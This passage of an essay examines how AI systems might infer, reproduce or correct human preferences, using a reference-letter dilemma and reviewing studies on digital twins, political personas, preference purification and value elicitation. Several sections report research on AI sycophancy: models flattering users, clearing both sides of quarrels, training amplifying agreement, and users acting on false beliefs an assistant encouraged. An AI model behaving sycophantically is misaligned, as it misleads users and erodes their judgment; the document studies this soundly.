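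In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the politeness model to the choices of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the models to be informative, to make someone feel good, or to do both. These instructions shifted the estimated weights in predictable directions, and more sharply than they had for people. Without these instructions, versions that reasoned before answering projected more concern with being informative than versions that didn't.

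When told to make someone feel good, the models put a high weight on appearing kind but low weights on informing the listener and on actually pleasing them. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this combination is a sign of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. They haven't yet checked whether the same combination appears in models trained to be sycophantic. They also followed two smaller models through training on human or synthetic feedback. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and seemed to depend more on the original model than on the choice of feedback data.

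These weights summarise which replies a language model picks, but they don't establish that it has the corresponding goals. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not trade off the same three goals as people. The same doubt would apply if a learner fitted the politeness model to a user's letters. Fitting it would also require knowing what else the user could have written, which is much harder for a whole letter than for a choice of eight replies.

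### Data that would separate the explanations

To distinguish fear of disapproval from concern for the friend's feelings, a learner needs situations where the observer changes but the consequences of the letter don't. The table shows how often the writer would be candid under each explanation, assuming that the letter affects the friend's job prospects equally in every case and that the acquaintances' disapproval matters to the writer as much as the friend's.

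| Situation | Fear of disapproval | Concern for the friend's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| The letter is confidential | 70% | 70% |
| The friend reads the letter and knows who wrote it | 30% | 30% |
| The friend reads the letter but can't tell who wrote it | 70% | 30% |
| Mutual acquaintances read the letter but the friend never learns what it says | 30% | 70% |

The employer would still have to know who wrote the letter, since an anonymous reference might carry less weight. If the friend reads the letter without knowing who wrote it, each candid letter multiplies the odds that the writer is motivated by fear by 7/3, and each warm one divides them by the same amount. If fear is the motive, it would take about nine such letters, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1, and hardly anyone writes that many. An assistant could ask the writer to imagine these situations instead, but in the electric-shock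 experiments people's hypothetical answers only modestly predicted what they did.

Observing a person in different company can also help a learner separate their own wants from their concern for others. Someone who always lets a colleague have the window seat may dislike the seat, or may know that the colleague loves it. If they take it when travelling with somebody who hates window seats, they were probably being considerate to the colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a general version of this. They assume each person pursues their own reward plus a weighted average of everyone else's. Observing one group isn't enough to recover each person's own reward, even if the learner knows how much they care about others. Observing the same people in several sufficiently different groups can make it possible, and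 in the best case, adding one extra person and observing three groups is enough.

Their proof assumes that people know what the others want and care about others equally, whoever is present. The second assumption is doubtful when people fear disapproval, because they usually fear some audiences more than others. A writer who is warm only when a particular friend is watching might be unusually fond of that friend or unusually afraid of them.

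A more direct approach is to ask people for their reasons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (*From Weights to Words*, 2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in a set of moral dilemmas and group them into ten themes, such as whether an action protects privacy. After a participant made a choice, the system showed them in plain language what it would infer about their preferences, and they could reject or edit these inferences. Across experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the edits could improve predictions of further choices, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves.

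The writer could use a system like this to reject the inference that they don't care about honesty. But better predictions don't prove that the reasons are true, and people can deny real influences on their answers, as they did in the trolley experiments that varied the victim's name. A writer who feared a friend's anger might also prefer to call the motive kindness, especially to an assistant whose opinion they care about.

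Even if the learner knew that the motive was fear of disapproval, it might still need to know the writer's meta-preferences, because a writer who regrets that fear and one who approves of it could write the same letters in all four situations in the table. Other behaviour might distinguish them. A writer who asks the employer to keep the letter confidential before starting on it is a little like the person who took the long way round to avoid the donuts, and probably wants candour to outweigh the competing motive. The learner still couldn't tell from this request whether the writer feared the friend's anger or wanted to spare the friend's feelings, because confidentiality would prevent both the anger and the hurt.

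The assistant could ask which motive the writer wants to prevail. But the answer is also behaviour, so on Armstrong and Mindermann's account the learner has to assume, rather than discover, that it is sincere and well informed. They also point out that even the order of the questions can change people's judgments about their own values. The assistant would therefore learn more by asking several times, including after the writer has sent the letter and seen how the friend took it.

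## What happens when an AI system reproduces the resolutions it observes?

An assistant that can't tell why the writer of the reference letter was warm can still copy the writer's habits, because it can predict their next one without understanding their motives.

### The case for reproduction

The user knows the friend, will see them again, and has already decided how much honesty to give up. An assistant that drafts a franker letter reopens that decision, and if the friend is furious, only the user loses a friendship. People also have a real interest in their standing with others. The students Pagliaro and colleagues surveyed expected their group to reject them for behaving immorally, and someone who gives up a little candour to avoid that kind of rejection may be making a good trade.

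Correcting the writer would also require someone to decide which of the writer's motives count, and research on the true self suggests that a developer would tend to pick the motives they admire. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, they argue that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering the user, even with good intentions. They also found about 50 cases in which users had sent partners, relatives and others messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many of these users regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Drafts closer to what they would have written themselves might have spared them that regret.

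Choices also contain information that people can't put into words. As *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out, people may know that they prefer one plate of nachos to another without knowing how they reached that preference. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the news categories that 698 readers said they liked with the ones they clicked on. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked on most was among those they had named. But on average, only 23% of the categories a reader had named or clicked on were in both groups. A recommender that relied on what readers said would have missed much of what they read.

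These arguments are about what the assistant owes the user. They don't address the interests of the employer, who never agreed to the bargain and receives a misleading letter.

### Simulating a person

Reproduction is clearly right for some tasks. A researcher who simulates survey respondents wants to know what people will answer, even when vanity or fear influences them. Suppose 60% of a club's members would vote to remove the treasurer in a secret ballot, but only 35% would in a show of hands. A simulation that replaced their public answers with their private ones would predict the wrong result for a show of hands. Someone who asks for a condolence note in their own voice also wants the assistant to copy their tact as well as their vocabulary.

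Developers have tried to build such copies by giving a language model a lot of information about one person and asking it to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two encouraging early studies of these "digital twins". One used two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people. On a long-running American social survey, the twins matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own earlier answers. The other used over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions and reached 88% on a similar measure, but its twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

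Peng and colleagues invited people from the second study back for 19 new studies covering topics such as politics, privacy and hiring. They compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

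| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Language model with the person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given hundreds of answers about a person's personality, abilities and economic preferences were hardly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, but they were better at ranking people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. The demographic twins might both answer 3, while the fuller twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the fuller twins put the two people in the right order.

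The twins' answers correlated less with those of their human counterparts on questions where some answers were more socially desirable than others, and the twins seemed more inclined to give the desirable answer. They were also more rational than people, in that they did better on questions with correct answers and did not show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. They showed people's usual bias towards a default option in a classic experiment, which the model had probably encountered in training, but not in a new one. A twin of the letter writer might therefore be more tactful than the writer and less swayed by circumstances.

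Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version had an average correlation above 0.23. Models released since then may do better.

Accuracy is also a poor target for a twin meant to reproduce a person's inconsistency. On some of the controversial pairs in the kidney experiments, a twin that always gave a person's usual answer would match them about 86% of the time. A twin that departed from that answer as often as the person does, but at random, would match them only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A developer who selected twins for accuracy would therefore choose the first, which is more consistent than the person and so useless for studying how often people change their minds.

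### Political personas

A developer can also tell a model to answer as a type of person, such as a conservative, instead of copying an individual. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that in two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, left-wing and right-wing personas were each more sensitive to hate speech against their own side. In a smaller model, left-wing personas labelled more content as hateful, whichever side it attacked. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that partisan personas also made models' endorsements of political messages more polarised, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques.

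These results look like the partisan bias that Ditto and colleagues found in people. But a model with a persona can't lose friends by disagreeing with its party, and it may only be imitating how partisans write. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether models without a persona respond to the cues that bias people. They gave ten models the materials from four political experiments originally run on 8,558 people. In one, telling people they would have to justify their party affiliation had moved their opinions of an energy law towards their party's position.

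Across the experimental conditions, none of the models' average answers correlated strongly with people's. Some models declined to answer so often that the researchers excluded them from many comparisons. Pate and colleagues cite other studies in which personas did produce something like motivated reasoning. The bias therefore seems to depend more on the persona than on the cues that trigger it in people, although none of these experiments compares the two directly.

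An assistant that has been given no persona may still adopt a political slant from its user's profile. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on neutral news items based on 450 policy dilemmas. In one item, stricter air quality standards led to more investment in renewable energy but raised manufacturers' costs. Each request included a description of the user's political type, an opinion in the user's own words, both, or neither. Three language models scored each reply on a scale from far left to far right.

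The models that shifted most towards a user's stated opinion weren't necessarily the ones that shifted most in response to the user's political type. When the models had both pieces of information, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Giving a model its own political persona changed its starting position but had little effect on how far the user's information moved it.

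A model that responds only to a political label is reproducing a stereotype, whereas one that shifts towards a stated opinion is at least reproducing something the user said. A conservative who supports strict air quality standards might get a commentary suited to a conservative who opposes them. Peng and colleagues found a similar problem in their twins, whose answers were closer to those of twins based on demographics alone than to those of the people they were meant to copy.

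### How ratings become agreement

A general assistant trained on people's ratings can learn to reproduce the raters' preference for agreement. In *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for sycophancy, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in data that developers use to train reward models. In comparisons of answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In another sample of 10,000 comparisons, the figures were 5% and 4%. Preferred answers were also more often indirect. These differences are small, but training can enlarge them.

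Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model, while penalising it for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. With the standard penalty, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(δ/τ), where δ is the difference between the replies' scores and τ is the strength of the penalty. If raters choose an affirming reply over a frank one 55% of the time, the reward model will learn a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If τ is 0.1 and the chatbot originally affirmed users half the time, training multiplies the odds of affirmation by about 7.4, so the chatbot then affirms users 88% of the time.

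Raters preferred the frank reply in 45% of comparisons, yet the trained chatbot gives it only 12% of the time. A system that maximises a score therefore doesn't reproduce the mixture of judgments it learned from. The 12% is only an illustration, because real replies differ in many ways besides frankness and developers use more than ratings to train assistants. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how bias passes from comparisons to the reward model and then to the chatbot, and proposes a change to training that stops agreement with users from increasing.

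Users' feedback may push in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, adopt moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This could mean that people like being misled, or that they sometimes want someone else to decide.

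### Affirming either side of a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Yudkin and colleagues studied, all with writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included lying and forging a signature.

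A model might disagree with Reddit users because its moral standards differ from theirs, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested both sides of each quarrel. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the community had cleared and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards should not clear both people, but on average the models did so in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for the worst model, a small version of Llama 3. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this behavior in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. All the models in the original test date from 2025 or earlier, so the average is weak evidence about current assistants.

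A model that clears both sides in these quarrels may also approve of both letters, even though the letter writer's conflict is between two of their own values rather than between two people. It may praise the writer's loyalty if they lean towards warmth and their integrity if they lean towards candour, so the writer would learn nothing from asking.

### Effects on the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, to see how affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model set up to be either affirming or critical.

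| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are differences on seven-point scales between people who received affirmation and those who received criticism. Repairing the relationship included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received affirmation. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these judgments. The affirming replies were less likely to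 mention the other person's perspective, which may partly explain their effect.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate how much affirmation reduced people's willingness to apologise from how much criticism increased it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The effect was also smallest in the live conversations, which are closest to ordinary use. Immediately afterwards, participants reported what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologised.

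Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and those who discussed a real quarrel trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. Many described affirming models as "objective" or "fair". If the assistant approves of the warm letter, the letter writer may therefore treat its approval as independent confirmation when it only repeats their own decision. The assistant might then treat the writer's increased confidence as further evidence that they want warm letters.

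### Is sycophancy a poor model of the user?

A defender of reproduction could reply that a sycophantic assistant doesn't reproduce its user's judgments. Someone who asks whether they were wrong may want an honest answer, and an assistant that excuses everyone has the wrong model of that user. The remedy would be a more accurate model of what each person wants.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. A model that cleared a random 69% of users would clear both sides of a quarrel 48% of the time (0.69²), which is the average that Cheng, Yu and colleagues found. When they rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging the user directly, the rate of clearing both sides changed by no more than five percentage points for the three models they report. This suggests that the models often favour whichever side's account they are given, rather than inferring what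 a particular user wants. When the researchers told models to be less affirming where appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every case or to almost none.

But a more accurate model of users could also make an assistant more sycophantic. The people who discussed their real quarrels rated affirming replies higher on average. A system that predicted those ratings perfectly and chose replies to maximise them would have an even stronger incentive to affirm. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model more about a user can also give it more to agree with. The defender's reply therefore works only if the assistant aims at something other than immediate approval.

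An assistant can also predict what a user hopes to hear without having to say it. It might correctly infer that the letter writer wants reassurance, draft the warm letter they asked for, and mention that the employer will rely on the claim about meeting deadlines. Knowing the writer better would help it raise the point tactfully, but whether it raises the point at all depends on what its developers trained it to do with that knowledge.

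### What people like now and what they endorse later

If immediate approval is a poor target, a system could try to predict what people will be glad to have received. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train one recommender to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The ideal-preference recommender was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference recommender was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

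In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and then received a recommendation for one of the remaining ten. The recommendation came from one of the two recommenders or was random. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. The table compares the two recommenders for the 2,504 people to whom they would have recommended different articles.

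| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People chose and enjoyed the articles they actually wanted, but felt better off with the ones they ideally wanted. They were also willing to pay about 19% more per month for the recommender that targeted their ideal preferences. A company that counts only clicks would conclude that the recommender targeting actual preferences serves its users better. Both recommenders beat random selection on every outcome, so knowing what people actually want is still useful.

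The gap between the two sets of outcomes may not last, because participants read one article and answered minutes later. Saying one would use a service again also doesn't prove it was good for the user, since people preferred to return to the affirming chatbots, which had made them less willing to apologise.

Delay wouldn't always produce a better judgment either. Sharma and colleagues found that some users had acted on false beliefs Claude had encouraged, for example by ending relationships, and that most of these users still held the beliefs afterward. If an assistant persuades a user that the friend's work was good, the user may still endorse the warm letter a year later, especially if they never hear how the friend did in the job.

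The ideals people report may also be shaped by how they want to be seen. Someone may say that they would ideally read about pensions because it sounds responsible, and for the same reason say afterwards that their time was well spent. Khambatta and colleagues didn't vary who would see the answers, so they can't rule this out. The letter writer might likewise tell an assistant that they would ideally be frank, because a person of integrity would say so, while still wanting the friend to read a warm letter. If the assistant acted on this stated ideal, it would replace a resolution shaped by concern for the friend's opinion with one shaped by concern for the assistant's.

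## When may an AI system correct a resolution, and by what standard?

An assistant that won't reproduce the warm letter has to decide what was wrong with it. The writer may have been mistaken about a fact. They may have given in to a motive they wish they didn't have. Or they may care more about their friends than about employers, in which case it isn't clear that anything went wrong.

### False beliefs, disowned motives and values

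Suppose the writer is warm because they think the friend will read the letter, but references are confidential according to the employer's form. The assistant can point this out, and the writer can check the form. They may then switch to candour, or stay warm out of loyalty. Either way, the correction relies only on the writer's own aims. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention their earlier research, in which students' educational preferences rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and changed when the students learned better.

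The writer's belief that the friend's work was good is harder to correct, because a loyal writer may dismiss every critical appraisal. The assistant also never saw the work, so it may itself be wrong.

An assistant can do more when the writer has disowned the motive. Suppose the writer told the assistant last month that they hate how easily they give in to friends. The assistant can then draft a franker version, remind the writer of the remark, and let them choose. Without such a remark, it has little evidence that the writer rejects the motive. Its own suspicion of social pressure isn't enough, because many people approve of their own biases, and observers tend to see a person's true self in whatever the observers themselves admire.

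Finally, suppose the writer knows the letter is confidential, has thought about it, and believes that friends come first. A candid draft would then not correct any mistake by the writer's own standards. The assistant might still refuse to state that the friend never missed a deadline, to protect the employer, who will rely on that statement. It can refuse openly without changing its model of the writer. If it instead recorded that the writer really wants candour, it would be wrong about the writer and would repeat the error in the next letter.

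### What the writer would want under better conditions

A common standard for correction is what the person would prefer with full information, time to reflect and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues note that many fields treat respecting these idealised preferences as the way to serve someone's real interests.

The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. If some people's extrapolated selves favoured candid references and others' favoured warm ones, the standard would not determine how the assistant should write the letter.

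Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that it is unclear how a system would do the extrapolation. They also think the extrapolation treats people as black boxes. The system would observe people's behaviour, simulate what they might want and pursue the result, and nobody could easily check whether it had got their values right.

Even for a single person, someone has to decide which conditions count as better. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that attempts to clean up preferences bring in outside moral judgments, such as what counts as full information. The letter writer could learn more about the friend's unpaid rent or about the colleagues who would cover for the friend. Both are relevant, and whichever the writer pictures more vividly may determine what the writer decides. Time to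 think isn't neutral either, since someone who reflects long enough may drift into values they would reject today.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Behavioural economists have a similar programme. When a person's choices contradict one another, these economists treat some as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and judge policies by how well they satisfy the reconstructed preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this programme in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They take the name "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

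One of their examples is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked whether they would sell. Students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, so it seems irrational for the valuations to differ so much. But the difference doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

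In another experiment, workers picked snacks to receive a week later. They chose unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Hunger explains the difference, but it doesn't show that an apple is the right choice. Similarly, if a writer is candid in most confidential letters but warm in most that a friend will read, someone who wants to purify the writer's preferences still has to decide which habit is the mistake.

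Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. According to Infante and colleagues, this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists study the shell in detail, but they assume the inner agent is rational and offer no psychology of it. A letter writer with unlimited cognitive abilities might predict exactly how angry the friend would be and how much the employer would lose, but would still have to decide how much each matters.

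Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely assume that they would prefer to pay less, because price ranks the tariffs independently of what customers think. Whether the letter is confidential can also be checked independently, by looking at the form, but there is no such independent standard for ranking candour above warmth.

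Hausman supports purification as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudges. *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to him by Infante and colleagues, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent if it relies on whether a person's attitudes fit together (structural rationality) instead of on how the person reasons. This answers the objection that purification rests on bad psychology. But the letter writer could become consistent by always being candid or by always being warm, so an assistant couldn't decide which letter to draft from coherence alone.

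### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. In 2019, Armstrong proposed getting around this limit by constructing a person's preferences from their mental models. He was explicit that this method would construct the preferences rather than discover them.

The first step is to find partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within the mental model a person is using at the time. "I wish I was rich" is one, because it compares being rich with being poor. Each partial preference has a weight that represents its strength. Armstrong gets around the impossibility result by choosing to count these comparisons as preferences, and he acknowledges that this choice is a normative assumption.

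People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the second step is to work out how they would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long exchange could create the preferences it was meant to find. Answers about extreme or unfamiliar situations get less weight.

Next, the system groups similar partial preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Suppose the writer has three partial preferences about the letter. Honesty adds 5 points to the candid letter, concern for the friend's prospects subtracts 4, and fear of the friend's anger subtracts 3. The candid letter scores 2 points lower than the warm one, so the synthesis favours the warm letter.

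Meta-preferences then adjust the weights. The table shows what happens if the writer wishes they were less afraid of their friends' anger.

| Wish to be less afraid | Honesty | Friend's prospects | Fear of anger | Candid letter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Weak (reduces the fear's weight by a quarter) | +5 | −4 | −2.25 | −1.25 |
| Strong (reduces it by four fifths) | +5 | −4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

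The warm letter stays ahead unless the wish is strong enough to reverse the order. Armstrong intends the result to depend on the wish's strength. In his example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

Armstrong treats identity preferences, which concern what kind of person someone is, separately from other preferences. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, unlike wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks identity preferences may be more fragile than others, and suggests combining them with a smooth minimum, a softened version of taking the lowest score, instead of a sum. Suppose the candid letter scores 9 for being an honest person and 2 for being a loyal friend, and the warm letter scores 2 and 9. A truthful letter that dwells on the friend's strengths, along with help preparing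 for interviews, scores 6 and 5. All three options add up to 11, but the last has the highest minimum, so the rule for combining scores can decide the outcome. Armstrong thinks the person's own exchange rates between preferences should ultimately settle it, though.

The synthesis also removes false beliefs. Armstrong imagines someone who wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. The system would record that they want happiness and respect. If they were deluded about what dating this person would bring, the system would push them away from that person.

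Armstrong's method would change a socially driven choice if the person were wrong about how to win approval, but it wouldn't discount the desire for approval unless the person had a meta-preference against it. If the letter writer is warm to keep the friend's respect, and the friend would actually respect candour more, the synthesis favours candour. If candour would make the friend furious, the reason for warmth remains. Armstrong accepts that although the synthesis removes a person's factual errors, a bigoted person would still get bigoted preferences.

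The example also depends on correctly identifying what the person wants. They may have come to want this particular relationship for its own sake, and then a list containing only happiness and respect would omit what matters most to them. Nobody can yet read a person's mental models directly from their brain, so Armstrong suggests relying on what people say in situations where they are likely to be truthful.

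*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, suggests that much of the difficulty is probably hidden in this first step. It also warns that people often describe ways of reasoning that would be disastrous for a machine to follow, so each extra layer of meta-preferences makes the outcome less trustworthy. In the comments below it, the critic adds that people sometimes give foolish answers about remote situations to protect their self-image. The writer's stated wish to be less afraid of friends may therefore also be partly a way to protect a self-image.

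### The circularity of ideal conditions

Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, find the idea of idealised preferences circular. Calm reflection and other ideal conditions are supposed to reveal which of a person's preferences should prevail, but wanting to settle the matter under those conditions is itself a meta-preference, and not everyone has it. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Franklin and colleagues also cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones.

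The letter writer might say that they understood what they owed their friend only when they imagined the friend reading the letter. If an assistant insisted on what they would write alone after a week's thought, it would be imposing its own view of when people see clearly. Even if the writer prefers to decide calmly, that may be a weak meta-preference, which Franklin and colleagues wouldn't automatically let override a strong ordinary preference.

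Someone still has to decide how much weight a meta-preference gets. A further meta-preference could settle that, but it would need a weight as well. Armstrong stops the regress by starting from a method of synthesis that the designer chooses and that meta-preferences can modify only in specified ways.

An assistant can still correct a resolution despite this circularity, but it can't claim that calm reflection is a neutral test for everybody. For example, if the writer asks the assistant to remind them to sleep on difficult letters, the assistant can hold them to that condition because they chose it.

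### Letting people revise their own values

If the conditions have to come from the user, an assistant could help users examine their own values instead of calculating the answer for them. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 500 people chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three people: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to deal with a son who wouldn't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

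A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed participants about what they pay attention to when they make such choices. It tried to get past slogans and exclude considerations that were only means to an end. The interview produced a card describing a value. People who all say they value honesty can produce quite different cards, because one might attend to the limits of their evidence and another to how the listener could misread them. In the letter case, the chatbot might ask whether the writer sees paying attention to the friend's anger as part of living well or only as a way to avoid trouble.

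GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants completed a card. Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly.

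These figures show that people liked the process, but they don't show that it made anyone wiser. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. Also telling each story with the change reversed would help show how much the storytelling influenced their judgments. The graph also combines many people's judgments, so an assistant that told the letter writer that most people consider candour wiser would be exposing them to another audience's opinion.

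*Full-Stack Alignment*, whose authors include all three researchers, develops the approach without recruiting new participants. It proposes that one value improves on another if it corrects an error or omission in the other, or explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for the person one is talking to might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. The letter writer might find that respect for everyone who relies on the letter allows them to emphasise the friend's strengths but not to invent any. Edelman and colleagues want assistants to help users clarify their values in this way, but they say that how to distinguish such help from subtle manipulation is an open question.

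In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) modelled each person's values separately. Their system shows someone a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour and asks them to explain their judgments. It then guesses which features they are relying on, suggests others, and asks about the case where it is least certain. A language model uses the whole conversation to predict the person's further judgments, serving as a reward model for that person alone.

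In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent behaved respectfully as it gathered apples and cleared rubbish among its neighbours' orchards. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in a crash. The table compares the system with a similar one without the reflective dialogue.

| Study | Participants | Accuracy without reflection | Accuracy with reflection |
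|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour | 21 | 59% | 68% |
| Self-driving car | 9 | 53% | 65% |

The second result was only borderline significant. In that study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's answers reached 79%, so the dialogue is mainly useful when there are few examples to learn from. Both studies used GPT-3.5, which is now old, and newer models might predict people's judgments better.

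The first study also gives designers reason to be cautious about defining values for their users. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only two people relied on exactly the same set. A single network trained on everyone's answers did no better than chance.

However, the system partly created the values it learned. Five participants in the first study reconsidered their idea of respect after seeing its suggestions. Participants also judged the test cases after the dialogue, so a system that persuaded people to adopt its own definition could also have scored well. To find out whether reflection helped participants express views they already held, a study would need to compare their judgments from before and after the dialogue, and ask them again weeks later.

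### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose limiting that influence with five constraints, which they call meta-preferences.

| Constraint | Requirement | For the letter writer |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among the person's wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | The assistant avoids setting their fear against their wish to be honest |
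| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't later wish that things had gone differently | They still stand behind the letter a year later |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to where they would have been otherwise | A few drafts don't transform how they treat friends |
| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the beliefs behind their preferences don't grow | The assistant doesn't exaggerate how good the friend's work was |
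| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less the system knows about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | The assistant offers two drafts |

The fourth constraint applies to factual errors but not to moral disagreements, so the assistant could mention the confidentiality rule but could not treat loyalty as an error. The second constraint is risky on its own because the person judges the outcome by whatever preferences they end up with. If an assistant talked the writer into valuing candour above everything, the writer would be glad to have been candid.

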